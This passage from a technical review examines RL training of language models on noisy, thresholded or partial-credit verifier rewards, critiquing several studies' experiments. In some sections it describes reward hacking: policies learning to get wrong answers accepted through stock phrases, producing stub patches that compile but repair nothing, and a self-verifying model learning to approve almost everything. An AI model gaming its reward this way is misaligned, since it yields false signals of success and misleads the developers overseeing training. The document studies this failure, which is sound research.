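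The corrected run came out ahead in all 16 comparisons with random flips under Dr. GRPO, so chance cannot explain the whole difference. But larger updates might have helped even without the correction. Testing this would have required tuning the learning rate and the KL weight for the uncorrected runs too, and the researchers report no such tuning.

The same gap affects their most striking result. At the three lowest noise levels, Llama-3.2-1B trained with the correction beat the clean run, which had no flipped rewards, by 2.8 to 5.4 points. They suggest that the correction may act as regularisation, keeping the model from fitting its training data too closely. A simpler possibility is that the clean run's settings did not suit Llama. Multiplying that run's advantages by 1.43, as the correction did at error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, might have improved it too.

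A shorter experiment, with 50 updates of Llama-3.2-1B, varied clipping, a standard safeguard that limits how much one update can change the probability of a response. The main experiments used no clipping. The results at flip rates of 0.3 and 0.4 were as follows.

| Clipping | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.77% | 47.40% |
| PPO's usual limits | 48.52% | 56.18% |
| Tight limits | 34.36% | 33.13% |

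Ordinary clipping alone did slightly better than the correction alone, and the two together did best. El Mansouri and colleagues conclude that clipping is no substitute for the correction. But the correction's benefit disappeared under tight limits, which leave little room for larger updates, and shrank to about one point at the two milder noise levels. One would expect this if the correction works mainly by enlarging updates.

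### Reward models with a threshold at zero

For the second stage, the researchers took three publicly available reward models and gave positive scores a reward of 1 and negative scores a reward of 0. They consider a binary reward natural because answers in maths and code are objectively correct or incorrect. This is the argument from binary truth, which fails for the reasons given earlier. Their other reason is that binary rewards let them estimate the two error rates their correction needs, which concerns the method rather than the quality of the training signal. They report no run on raw scores or with a different threshold, so the experiment cannot show whether thresholding helped.

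To measure the error rates, the researchers set aside 20% of the training problems and introduced mistakes into half of the correct solutions, changing numbers in maths and adding bugs to code. The last column of the table gives an estimate of the highest $J$ a better threshold could reach, assuming that scores are normally distributed with the same spread for correct and incorrect answers.

| Reward model | Task | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | $J$ at zero | Estimated best $J$ |
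|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow's 8B outcome reward model | Maths | 0.216 | 0.324 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | Maths | 0.020 | 0.392 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Code | 0.53 | 0.233 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Zero is close to the best threshold for the 8B outcome reward model, which fits the earlier argument that zero has a definite meaning for this type of model. For AceMath, zero looks much too strict. Lowering the threshold by 0.9 standard deviations would cut the false-negative rate from 39% to about 12% and raise the false-positive rate from 2% to about 12%, increasing $J$ by 0.17. A multiplier can't achieve this gain because it doesn't correct any wrong labels. RM-Mistral separates good code from bad so poorly that no threshold would help much.

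The next table shows the results of training on these rewards with Dr. GRPO. The code problems come from APPS, a collection of programming tasks.

| Policy | Reward model | Task | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 8B outcome reward model | GSM8K | 72.61% | 74.88% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | GSM8K | 70.90% | 73.20% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8B outcome reward model | GSM8K | 63.98% | 68.50% |
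| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | GSM8K | 52.52% | 59.21% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | RM-Mistral-7B | APPS | 9.01% | 10.50% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | RM-Mistral-7B | APPS | 8.55% | 8.68% |

The correction again improved the results in every case, although the two gains for Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K are smaller than the 3.65 points that separated two equivalent GRPO runs. With the 8B model's rewards, both corrected policies also beat the runs trained on perfect verdicts (74.33% and 65.69%). Rewards from a model that mislabels about a quarter of a balanced sample should not produce a better policy than perfect verdicts do, so this is another sign that the runs trained on perfect verdicts could have scored higher.

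### AceMath's higher $J$ and lower accuracy

AceMath has the higher $J$, so under the random-flip model its Dr. GRPO updates should be 28% larger than those from the 8B model. Yet uncorrected training on AceMath's rewards gave lower accuracy for both policies, by 1.7 points for Qwen and 11.5 for Llama. AceMath's rewards also gave lower accuracy in the GRPO runs with Qwen.

The measured $J$ was evidently a poor guide to how well a thresholded reward model would train a policy. Random flips at $J = 0.5$ gave 65.9% for Qwen and 53.0% for Llama. The 8B model has a slightly lower measured $J$ but gave 72.6% for Qwen and 64.0% for Llama. AceMath's $J$ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, where random flips gave Llama between 53.0% and 59.8%, but Llama reached only 52.5% with AceMath.

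One likely reason is that the researchers measured the error rates on the wrong kind of answer. A solution with an altered number often contradicts itself, which makes it easier to catch than a policy's own mistake, where each step may follow from an early misreading. AceMath's false-positive rate, measured at 2%, could therefore be much higher on the answers it scored in training. Its false-negative rate could also be inaccurate, because the policy didn't write the correct examples either.

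Sampling error may also contribute to the difference in $J$ between the two reward models. El Mansouri and colleagues describe 747 examples of each class, but two of their reported rates, 0.2157 and 0.3235, do not correspond to any whole number out of 747. They match 22 and 33 out of 102, and AceMath's rates fit the same denominator. If the sample was that small, the difference could be due to chance.

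Even accurate error rates don't show how the errors are distributed over prompts. AceMath could have a 39% false-negative rate because it rejects 39% of the correct answers to every problem. On problems the policy often solves, most groups of sampled answers would then still contain a rewarded one. AceMath could also have the same rate because it rejects every correct answer to 39% of the problems, which could happen if its zero point varies from prompt to prompt. The policy would then learn almost nothing from those problems.

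The researchers could have tested these explanations easily, because GSM8K has a reference answer for every training problem. They could have computed both error rates on the policy's own answers throughout training, but they report only final accuracies.

### Corrections for rule-based checkers and language-model judges

Cai and colleagues used verifiers that return a verdict directly, so there was no score to threshold. They trained four policies for one pass through DeepScaleR, a collection of maths problems, and measured average accuracy on six maths benchmarks. The first method took its rewards from a rule-based checker, and the second from a language model acting as judge. The third, appeals, sent a random tenth of the checker's rejections to TinyV, a small language model that can overturn them. The fourth added their forward correction, using a false-negative rate estimated from these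 appeals.

| Policy | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Checker with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

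The forward correction gave the best average for every policy, 1.4 to 2.4 points above the plain checker. But when policies had eight attempts at each problem and needed only one success, the plain checker was slightly ahead for two of the four.

Knowing the error rate probably did not produce these gains. The forward correction also replaces GRPO's baseline and drops its division by the standard deviation, and either change could have contributed. In a separate test with random flips and a true false-negative rate of 0.2, Cai and colleagues gave the method wrong values between 0.1 and 0.3, and accuracy hardly changed. They present this as robustness, but it also means that a rough guess would have worked about as well as a measurement.

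The same test supports the suspicion about step size. With the backward correction, which divides by $J$, accuracy stayed high when the researchers underestimated the noise and fell when they overestimated it. A wrong estimate changes only the size of the update in this method, so accuracy was sensitive to step size over a fairly narrow range.

Training without correction sometimes gave surprisingly bad results. In the experiment where false negatives depended on the answer's format, the false-positive rate was 0.2 and the false-negative rate was either 0.05 or 0.45, so $J$ was at least 0.35 for every format. Uncorrected training still lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. Uncorrected training also lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on tasks unrelated to the training. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science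 questions, its accuracy fell from 73.9% to 43.9%, but stayed near 74% with either correction.

Random flips with a positive $J$ should slow learning but not reverse it. Something else probably made the uncorrected runs unstable. One candidate is GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which the corrected runs omitted. A Dr. GRPO run on the uncorrected rewards would separate the effect of this division from that of the correction.

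### Do false positives hurt more than false negatives?

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction that the sign of $J$ determines whether training improves or worsens the model. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B with GRPO on Python programming tasks for two passes through the data and flipped the verdicts at random. Accuracy on held-out tasks rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. They plot averages over several runs with 95% confidence bands, so this result is less likely to be due to chance than those from the single runs on GSM8K.

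Their equations also predict that false positives and false negatives matter at different stages of training. Late in training, the share of wrong answers falls in proportion to $1/t^2$ without false negatives but only $1/t$ with them, where $t$ is training time. Training ten times as long then cuts the remaining errors by a factor of 100 in the first case and 10 in the second. The difference again comes from GRPO's divisor, which false negatives keep large even when nearly all answers are correct.

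The synthetic experiments on maths problems cannot test this prediction. In all five pairs of rates that El Mansouri and colleagues used with Dr. GRPO, the false-negative rate is exactly 0.1 higher than the false-positive rate, so the pairs vary $J$ but hardly vary the mix of errors. They ran one GRPO experiment with a higher false-positive rate than false-negative rate, but none with those two rates swapped. A direct test would hold $J$ fixed, for example at 0.6, and compare a false-positive rate of 0.4 and no false negatives with the reverse.

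Results with real verifiers are mixed on whether fewer false positives lead to better training. AceMath makes almost no false positives by its measured rates, yet both policies did worse when trained with it than with the 8B model, which makes many. The rule-based checker also makes almost no false positives, and all four policies did better when trained with it than with the language-model judge.

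The judge's poor showing does not require false positives to be especially harmful. On 500 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Cai and colleagues counted 52 false negatives and no false positives for the rule-based checker, against 81 false negatives and 168 false positives for a language-model verifier. If a share $x$ of the answers was correct, the language-model verifier had

$$J = 1 - \frac{0.336}{1-x} - \frac{0.162}{x}$$

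This expression is at most 0.04 for any $x$, so the verdicts contained almost no information about correctness. If the same verifier supplied the rewards in training, it is surprising that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved at all, from 25.2% to 29.6%. Llama-3.2-3B got worse, which can happen when $J$ is near or below zero.

The appeals come closer to a real comparison of the two error types, because they remove some false negatives and presumably add some false positives. Average accuracy was lower than with the plain checker for three of the four policies. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, TinyV overturned 23% of the rejections it saw, or about 2% of all responses, and accuracy dropped by 1.5 points. This fits the view that false positives are worse, but with so few labels changed, the drop could also be due to chance.

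### Errors that a policy can exploit

Random flips do not depend on the content of an answer, so a policy cannot learn to write answers that are more likely to be flipped in its favour. In experiments with real verifiers, a policy can learn to exploit errors this way, although most of the researchers did not look for it.

| Experiment | Source of the errors | Can a policy learn to get wrong answers accepted? |
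|---|---|---|
| El Mansouri and colleagues, flipped verdicts | Chance | No |
| Cai and colleagues, flipped verdicts | Chance | No |
| Rad and colleagues | Chance | No |
| Cai and colleagues, format-dependent errors | A fixed pseudo-random rule, with more false negatives for some formats | Hardly, since the false-positive rate is the same for all formats |
| El Mansouri and colleagues, thresholded scores | The reward model's mistakes | Yes |
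| Cai and colleagues, language-model judge | The judge's mistakes | Yes |
| *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* | Gaps in the tests for particular programming tasks | Yes |

Cai and colleagues cite earlier findings that language-model judges accept between 35% and 67% of wrong answers that open with a stock phrase announcing a step-by-step solution. A policy can learn to write such a phrase far more easily than to solve the problem, so it could earn rewards for wrong answers.

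A yes/no reward does not rule this out. In an invented example, a verifier accepts 70% of a policy's answers at the start of training, although only 30% are correct. At least 40% of all answers are therefore wrong but accepted. That is at least 57% of the wrong answers, so $J$ is at most 0.43. Training then raises the share accepted to 99% while the share correct falls to 2%. $J$ is now at most 0.01, but a developer who tracked only the average reward would just see the verifier accepting almost every answer.

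## Experiments: adding or removing partial credit on checkable tasks

Thresholding discards differences in quality between responses even when it labels every response correctly. To measure the effect, researchers have trained policies with and without partial credit, meaning intermediate rewards for responses that only partly succeed. The tasks range from drawing boxes on photographs to repairing code. Removing partial credit hurt performance a great deal on some tasks and hardly at all on others.

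### Drawing boxes around objects

Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) made the clearest measurement in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained an image network to draw a box around an object in a photograph. The score is the box's overlap with the true one, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. A perfect box scores 1. A box of the right size scores 0.5 if it is too far to one side by a third of its width, 0.75 if by a seventh, and 0.9 if by a nineteenth.

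A program computes the overlap from the object's known position. Unlike a reward-model score, the overlap contains no errors that a threshold could remove, so the experiment isolates what thresholding loses.

The researchers trained policies on three rewards: the overlap itself, a binary reward for overlap above 0.5, and a binary reward for overlap above 0.75. They then measured how often each policy's preferred box met three standards on new images. All figures are approximate.

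| Reward used in training | Overlap above 0.5 | Overlap above 0.75 | Overlap above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 78% | 63% | 39% |
| 1 if overlap exceeds 0.75 | 78% | 63% | 24% |
| 1 if overlap exceeds 0.5 | 78% | 30% | 2% |

Each policy trained with a binary reward fell behind only when the evaluation required more overlap than its training threshold. Drawing up to 1,024 samples per image during training did not close the gap. Under the lower threshold, boxes with overlaps of 0.51 and 0.99 earn the same reward, so extra samples provide no information about which is better.

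The threshold of 0.75 did at least as well as 0.5 at every standard. A threshold set at the level of quality users need may therefore lose little if they gain nothing from exceeding that level and enough samples pass for training to start.

The comparison has a possible confound, because the runs used two training methods. The binary runs used MaxRL, which maximises the logarithm of the probability of passing and so gives extra weight to images where passes are rare. The run on the full overlap used the researchers' new method, TailRL, which applies the same idea to every threshold between 0 and 1:

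$$J_{\text{TailRL}} = \int_0^1 \log \Pr(r > \tau)\, d\tau$$

Here $r$ is the reward of a sampled box. In practice, TailRL takes a group of samples and, at each threshold, divides one unit of credit equally among the samples above it. A sample's advantage is its total credit minus the group's average. For example, a group with overlaps of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 gets the following advantages.

| Overlap | TailRL on the overlap | MaxRL, threshold 0.5 | MaxRL, threshold 0.75 |
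|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.29 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| 0.6 | −0.01 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.4 | −0.11 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.2 | −0.18 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

With the threshold at 0.5, training reinforces the mediocre box as strongly as the excellent one. TailRL reinforces only the excellent box.

When rewards are 0 or 1, TailRL's formulas reduce exactly to MaxRL's, so all three runs amount to TailRL with different rewards. The confound is therefore small, and the loss comes from the threshold.

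It is less clear how much a threshold would hurt performance under other methods, because the binary test did not include GRPO or RLOO. Ramasubramanian and colleagues did train policies on the full overlap score with GRPO and with RLOO (which is equivalent to Dr. GRPO's advantage up to a constant factor). Both did worse than TailRL, even with 1,024 samples per image to TailRL's 16. At the 0.5 standard, MaxRL with a binary reward matched TailRL, so it appears to have beaten GRPO and RLOO with the full score, which suggests that a graded reward helps only if the training method uses it well.

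### A sweep over thresholds

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the threshold in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*. In one of their tasks, a language model estimates how much a simulated user cares about each attribute of a film, such as its plot or music, by asking the user to choose between pairs of films. The score is the cosine similarity between the estimated and true preferences, which is 1 if they match in direction. The model receives a reward of 1 if the similarity exceeds the threshold.

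The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with PPO at four thresholds. They also tested T³, their technique for ending a conversation early once the model stops making progress.

| Threshold | PPO | PPO with T³ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 55.3% | 63.0% |
| 0.88 | 42.0% | 49.0% |
| 0.90 | 33.7% | 37.7% |
| 0.95 | 4.3% | 3.7% |

Each percentage in the first column is the share of test cases above a similarity cutoff, and that cutoff probably moves with the training threshold. If so, the lower percentages at stricter thresholds don't show that stricter thresholds produce worse policies. The paper uses 0.88 for both in its main experiments but does not say outright which cutoff it applied to the other runs. If the cutoff had stayed at 0.88, training at 0.85 would have beaten the main setting by 13 points, and the researchers would have had little reason to prefer 0.88.

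Because the cutoff rises from run to run, the scores would fall even if all four runs had produced the same policy. For example, a single set of estimates could have 55% of its similarities above 0.85, 42% above 0.88, 34% above 0.90 and 4% above 0.95. The first column therefore cannot show which threshold is best for training.

Zou and colleagues attribute the low score at 0.95 to rewards becoming too rare for PPO to learn from. This is plausible, and the comparison within each row weakly supports it. T³ added 7.7, 7.0 and 4.0 points at the three lower thresholds but nothing at 0.95, as one would expect if training hardly worked there. However, with 300 test cases, the two scores at 0.95 correspond to only 13 and 11 successes.

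The object-localisation experiment avoided this problem by grading every policy at every standard. Doing the same here would have separated the effect of the training threshold from the difficulty of the test.

### Half credit for code that compiles

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, studied a task in which a language model repairs a program that does not compile. The task has a natural middle level between failure and genuine repair, because a patch can make the program compile just by deleting the faulty code or replacing it with a stub. The researchers had no tests to run during training, so another language model, Kimi-K2.5, judged whether each compiling patch was functionally equivalent to the developer's own repair.

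They compared a layered reward with two binary ones. In effect, the binary rewards threshold the layered reward on either side of its middle level.

| Result of the patch | Layered reward | Strict binary reward | Compile-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not compile | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compiles but is not a correct repair | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Compiles and is a correct repair | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The strict binary reward gave almost the same accuracy as the layered one. On 400 test problems, the policy trained with the binary reward repaired 47.5% correctly, compared with 48.0% for the layered reward, a difference of two problems. The limited size of the test set alone gives each figure a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the result does not show that half credit improves accuracy.

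Other measures favoured the layered reward more clearly. Of the policy's attempts to edit a file, 81% succeeded with the layered reward and 72% with the strict one. During training, the policy ran out of steps in 2.7% of attempts with the layered reward and 4.4% with the strict one. These differences had not yet led to noticeably fewer correct repairs with the strict reward, but they could matter in longer training.

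The experiment probably understates the value of half credit early in training, when full successes are rarest and half credit should help most. Both runs continued from a checkpoint trained with the layered reward for 239 steps, so both policies had already benefited from half credit.

However, full successes were not especially rare on this task. Before training, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct repaired 38.5% of the test problems. If it had the same chance on every training problem, 98% of groups of eight attempts would contain both a success and a failure. The true share is lower because problems differ in difficulty, but the strict reward could still provide a training signal in many groups.

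The compile-only reward did worse. The compile rate rose early and then fell back, while the share of correct repairs stayed flat or fell slightly. Thresholding a sound score at the wrong level can therefore encourage shortcuts.

With GRPO, the layered reward can create the same incentive on hard problems. Suppose that none of eight patches is a correct repair, but four compile. The four that compile get a reward of 0.5 and the others get 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.25. GRPO therefore gives the compiling patches an advantage of +1, the same as they would get from the compile-only reward. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the effect of giving only half credit. Dr. GRPO skips that division, so the advantages would be ±0.25 with the layered reward and ±0.5 with the compile-only reward.

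With either method, a patch with half credit becomes more likely while the group's mean reward is below 0.5, and less likely once the mean is above it. Partial credit can first move a weak policy towards incomplete solutions and later away from them, but the later move happens only on problems where the policy finds enough full solutions to raise the mean above 0.5.

### Checklists instead of single verdicts

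Instructions to a language model often contain several requirements, such as a length limit, a keyword to include and a format. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) turns each prompt into a checklist and uses a language model as a verifier, asking it separately for each item whether the response meets it. The reward is the share of items the verifier accepts. A response that meets two of three requirements earns about 0.67 if the verifier makes no mistakes.

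If only complete responses count as successes, partial credit gives incomplete ones too much reward, but averaging several verdicts makes the reward less noisy. Dash and colleagues work out when the reduction in noise outweighs the bias, compared with a holistic verifier that gives one yes/no verdict on the whole response.

Suppose the holistic verifier accepts a complete response with probability $p$ and rejects an incomplete one with probability $q$. Let $p'$ and $q'$ be the corresponding probabilities for single items. An incomplete response should earn 0, but the holistic verifier gives it 1 with probability $1-q$, so the reward's expected squared error is also $1-q$.

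If the response meets a share $\Delta$ of $K$ requirements, its average checklist reward is

$$1 - q' + J'\Delta, \qquad J' = p' + q' - 1$$

where $J'$ is the Youden index for single items. If the verifier's errors on different items are independent, the variance of this reward is at most $1/(4K)$. Adding the squared bias to the variance gives a sufficient condition for the checklist to be at least as accurate:

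$$(1 - q' + J'\Delta)^2 + \frac{1}{4K} \le 1 - q$$

For complete responses, it is enough that $p' \ge p$.

The researchers measured these probabilities for two open models from OpenAI, using responses that a rule-based checker could grade exactly.

| Verifier | Complete responses accepted | Met items accepted | Incomplete responses rejected | Unmet items rejected | $J$, whole response | $J'$, single item |
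|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.7% | 87.3% | 66.2% | 71.7% | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.2% | 86.0% | 70.9% | 71.2% | 0.26 | 0.57 |

Asking about each requirement separately produced much more reliable verdicts, mainly because the verifiers recognised a met requirement far more often than they recognised a complete response. For the smaller verifier and three requirements, the condition holds for a response that meets one requirement (0.31 against 0.34) but fails for a response that meets two (0.54 against 0.34). The theory's guarantee therefore doesn't cover near misses, which earn the most undeserved credit. Dash and colleagues tested a related condition on the bias alone, and 81.5% of the responses they sampled met it.

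This comparison makes partial credit look more harmful than it is under GRPO, which cancels any bonus that all responses in a group share. How well each reward separates complete responses from near misses is more relevant. The smaller verifier's error rates imply the following for three requirements, if errors are independent and the holistic error rate is the same for all incomplete responses.

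| Reward | Average for a complete response | Average with one requirement missed | Gap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole response | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.3 |
| Share of items accepted | 0.87 | 0.68 | 1.0 |
| 1 if all three items pass, otherwise 0 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 1.0 |

Both checklist rewards separate the two kinds of response about three times as well as the holistic verdict does, even though one of them is binary. For short checklists, most of the benefit seems to come from asking separate questions, with little from partial credit.

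Partial credit becomes more valuable as the number of requirements grows. With ten requirements, only 26% of complete responses would earn the all-or-nothing reward, because the verifier would usually reject at least one item by mistake. A response that misses five requirements would also get almost the same all-or-nothing reward as one that misses nine, while the share of accepted items would still separate them clearly.

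Checklist rewards worked well in training. The researchers trained a version of Cohere's Command R7B with GRPO and tested the model on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check.

| Source of the reward | IFEval after 500 steps |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 73.9% |
| Checklist with GPT-OSS-20B | 84.2% |
| Checklist with GPT-OSS-120B | 85.0% |
| Rule-based checker | 88.9% |

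These results show that a learned checklist reward can recover most of the gain from exact checking, but not how much of that gain comes from partial credit, because the checklist runs differ from the others in more than partial credit.

In shorter runs of 200 steps, the policy's score depended heavily on the quality of the verdicts. With GPT-OSS-20B as the verifier and checklists written by another model, the policy reached 82.4%. Replacing those checklists with the true requirements raised this to 85.9%. When the untrained policy served as the verifier, the score stayed at 73.8%, so partial credit from a poor verifier gave no improvement.

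Partial credit did not prevent exploitation either. Dash and colleagues used a single model as both policy and verifier and trained it on its own checklist scores. It learned to approve almost everything, and its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. This collapse did not occur when they also trained the model on labelled verdicts and penalized it for approving items in failed responses.

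Their method for such self-verifying models also offers a compromise between graded and binary rewards. If $s$ is the share of accepted items, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s = 1 \\ \beta s & \text{if } s < 1 \end{cases}$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, meeting two of three requirements earns 0.33, and meeting the last one adds 0.67. Setting $\beta$ to 0 makes the reward all-or-nothing. Comparing the two settings with the same checklists and verifier would isolate the effect of partial credit.

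### Ranking answers within the right and wrong classes

A reward model can supply partial credit for tasks that have a rule-based verifier but no natural level between correct and incorrect. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, October 2025) introduced one such method, HERO. It uses the verifier to decide which answers are correct, and the reward model only to rank answers within the correct group and within the incorrect group.

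HERO first sorts the sampled answers to a prompt into correct and incorrect. It then rescales the reward-model scores within each class, so that incorrect answers fall in a narrow band around 0 and correct ones in a narrow band around 1. Finally, it gives more weight to prompts whose scores vary more, since these tend to be harder.

Take the four answers from the earlier examples, with scores of 2.1, 0.4, −0.3 and −1.8, and suppose that those with scores 2.1 and −0.3 are correct. Bands that extend 0.1 on either side of 0 and 1 give these rewards:

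| Reward-model score | Verifier | Sign threshold | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Correct | 1 | 1.1 |
| 0.4 | Incorrect | 1 | 0.1 |
| −0.3 | Correct | 0 | 0.9 |
| −1.8 | Incorrect | 0 | −0.1 |

Unlike the sign threshold, HERO gives both correct answers much higher rewards than either incorrect one, whatever the reward model's scores, and still distinguishes between answers in the same class.

Tao and colleagues reported that HERO outperformed both training on the verifier alone and training on the reward model alone, on maths problems with easily checked answers and on problems whose answers are hard to verify. The advantage over the verifier alone suggests that some score differences within a class contain useful information, but it could also come from a separate change, the additional weight on harder prompts.

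HERO's narrow bands give less protection under GRPO than they seem to. If all four answers in the example are incorrect, HERO maps their scores linearly onto the band from −0.1 to 0.1. GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels this rescaling, so the advantages are the same as those from the raw scores. When the answers to a prompt are all correct or all incorrect, HERO therefore trains on the reward model's scores alone, apart from the weight it gives the prompt.

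HERO can also help most in such groups, because a binary verifier provides no signal there. But if a wrong answer scores higher only because it looks more polished, training rewards the kind of error the verifier was supposed to exclude. With Dr. GRPO, no advantage in this group would be much larger than 0.1.

### When partial credit leads nowhere

A policy can also get stuck on a mediocre solution that earns an intermediate reward. Ramasubramanian and colleagues observed this when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to make C++ programs run faster. An incorrect program earned 0, and a correct one earned its speedup, so a program twice as fast as the original earned 2 and an unchanged copy earned 1.

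Before training, 74.4% of the model's programs were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. With GRPO and RLOO, the policy learned to copy. More than 98% of its programs were correct, but its average reward settled just below 1. TailRL kept producing riskier rewrites and reached an average reward of 2.92, so copying was far from the best policy even for maximising average reward, which is what GRPO and RLOO are supposed to do.

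Training favours copying early on because copies are reliably correct. A rewrite that doubles the speed but is correct only 40% of the time earns 0.8 on average, less than a copy earns. As copies become more common, the policy produces fewer rewrites and has less chance to improve at them.

A threshold just above 1 would remove the reward for copying, but only 2.1% of the initial programs would pass. Even if this rate were the same for every program, only about 29% of groups of 16 samples would contain a success, and the rest would produce no update. A threshold would also give a 10% speedup and a tenfold speedup the same reward.

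Partial credit can also fail without such a shortcut. In another experiment, Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained a small model to find the shortest path through a maze, with credit for ending closer to the goal and for taking shorter routes. The weakest starting policy found a shortest path about once in 10,000 attempts, so a binary reward for shortest paths would have given a signal in only about 0.2% of groups of 16 attempts. The graded reward could rank the attempts in most groups, yet GRPO and RLOO failed to learn reliably from the weakest starting policies. TailRL, which gives more weight to rare high rewards, did learn.

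A 2015 result from Zaremba and colleagues also favours binary rewards. They reported faster training with 0/1 rewards than with continuous ones. But faster training does not rule out a loss of quality above the threshold like the one in the object-localisation experiment.

These cases differ partly in whether quality still matters beyond the threshold. A tight box is better than a loose one, so a threshold of 0.5 discards differences that users care about. A correct code repair leaves less to improve, and the strict binary reward lost almost nothing on that task.

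Below the threshold, the value of partial credit depends on whether a partly successful response is a step towards a fully successful one. Small adjustments can turn a box that overlaps the object by 0.4 into a good box, and each adjustment raises the score. But deleting a faulty line so that a program compiles doesn't bring it closer to a repair, and copying a program doesn't bring it closer to a faster one. Partial credit for these two responses rewards the policy for stopping there.

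Partial credit adds little when most groups contain both successes and failures, as they probably did in the code-repair experiment. It can help more when full successes are rare, but errors in the partial credit also do more damage then, because the group often has no complete solution to rank above the incomplete ones.

A developer can watch for this problem by tracking the share of responses at each reward level. If the middle level grows while full successes do not, the policy is probably learning to earn partial credit instead of solving the task. In the code-repair runs with the layered reward, the share of patches that earned half credit by compiling without being correct repairs stayed near 30% rather than growing.

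## Experiments: raw against discretised scores from learned judges

Discretising a score means rounding it to a few levels, and binarisation is the simplest case, with two levels. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 trained language models on graded and discretised versions of scores from learned judges, and their results differ on which works better.

### The case for discretising

Viswanathan and colleagues start from the fact that many prompts have several equally good answers. They give each response a whole-number utility $u$, so that equally good responses have the same utility. A good reward model should then separate responses with different utilities and tie responses with the same utility. They measure these two abilities at a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and treat any score gap up to $\varepsilon$ as a tie:

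$$D(\varepsilon) = P\big(r(a) > r(b) + \varepsilon \mid u(a) > u(b)\big)$$

$$S(\varepsilon) = P\big(|r(a) - r(b)| \le \varepsilon \mid u(a) = u(b)\big)$$

$D$ is discriminative ability, $S$ is specificity, and $1-S$ is oversensitivity. Standard accuracy tests for reward models mostly measure $D$, because one response in each pair is assumed to be better.

The main theorem concerns tasks with two utility levels, such as correct and incorrect. It assumes that the score rises by a fixed amount from the lower level to the higher one, plus an error. The error is uniformly distributed and always smaller than half that amount, so every correct answer outscores every incorrect one. With $\varepsilon$ measured as a fraction of the distance between the levels, the raw scores have

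$$D = 1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}, \qquad S = \varepsilon(2-\varepsilon)$$

At zero tolerance, discriminative ability $D$ is perfect, but specificity $S$ is zero because continuous scores almost never tie. A larger tolerance creates more ties, both between answers of equal correctness and between correct and incorrect answers. The average of $D$ and $S$ peaks at 5/6, when $\varepsilon = 2/3$. A threshold midway between the two levels gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every incorrect one, so the average is 1 at any tolerance below 1.

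The squared correlation with correctness, used earlier to compare rewards, gives the same ranking. If half of the answers are correct, it is 0.75 for the raw scores and 1 for the thresholded ones. But the theorem assumes that the two classes never overlap and that the developer knows the midpoint.

The researchers prove a similar result for normally distributed errors, where the classes do overlap. In the earlier example, with mean scores of 1 and −1, the threshold at zero has $D = 0.71$ and $S = 0.73$, which average 0.72. With raw scores, the highest average at any tolerance is 0.68. The threshold has the higher average for any amount of overlap.

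However, this average is a questionable measure of how useful a reward is for training. A reward model that gives every response the same score has $D = 0$ and $S = 1$, so its average is 0.5. Raw scores that rank every pair correctly also average 0.5 at zero tolerance, although a policy can learn from them and can't learn from a constant score. The measure also counts a tie between a good and a bad answer as no better than a reversal, even though a reversal trains the policy in the wrong direction and a tie only leaves out information. Only training runs can show whether a higher average leads to a better policy.

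### Reward clustering

A developer usually doesn't know how many levels of quality the answers to a prompt have, or where the boundaries lie. Viswanathan and colleagues propose a method called reward clustering, which estimates the levels separately for each group of sampled responses:

1. The reward model scores each response in the group as usual.
2. It scores each response four more times with dropout, which randomly switches off 2% of the network's units. The spread of these scores gives a standard deviation $\hat\sigma_i$ for each response.
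3. For each pair of responses, the algorithm treats the two scores as independent normal variables and calculates the probability that they differ by less than a chosen amount $\Delta$.
4. It merges responses into clusters, as long as this probability exceeds a chosen level $p^*$ for every pair in a cluster.
5. It ranks the clusters by mean score and uses the rank as the reward for every response in the cluster.

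The four answers from the earlier examples have scores of 2.1, 0.4, −0.3 and −1.8. If each score has a standard deviation of 0.3, and $\Delta = 1$ and $p^* = 0.6$, the middle two have a 76% probability of differing by less than 1, so they form a cluster. The probabilities for the other two neighbouring pairs are 5% and 12%.

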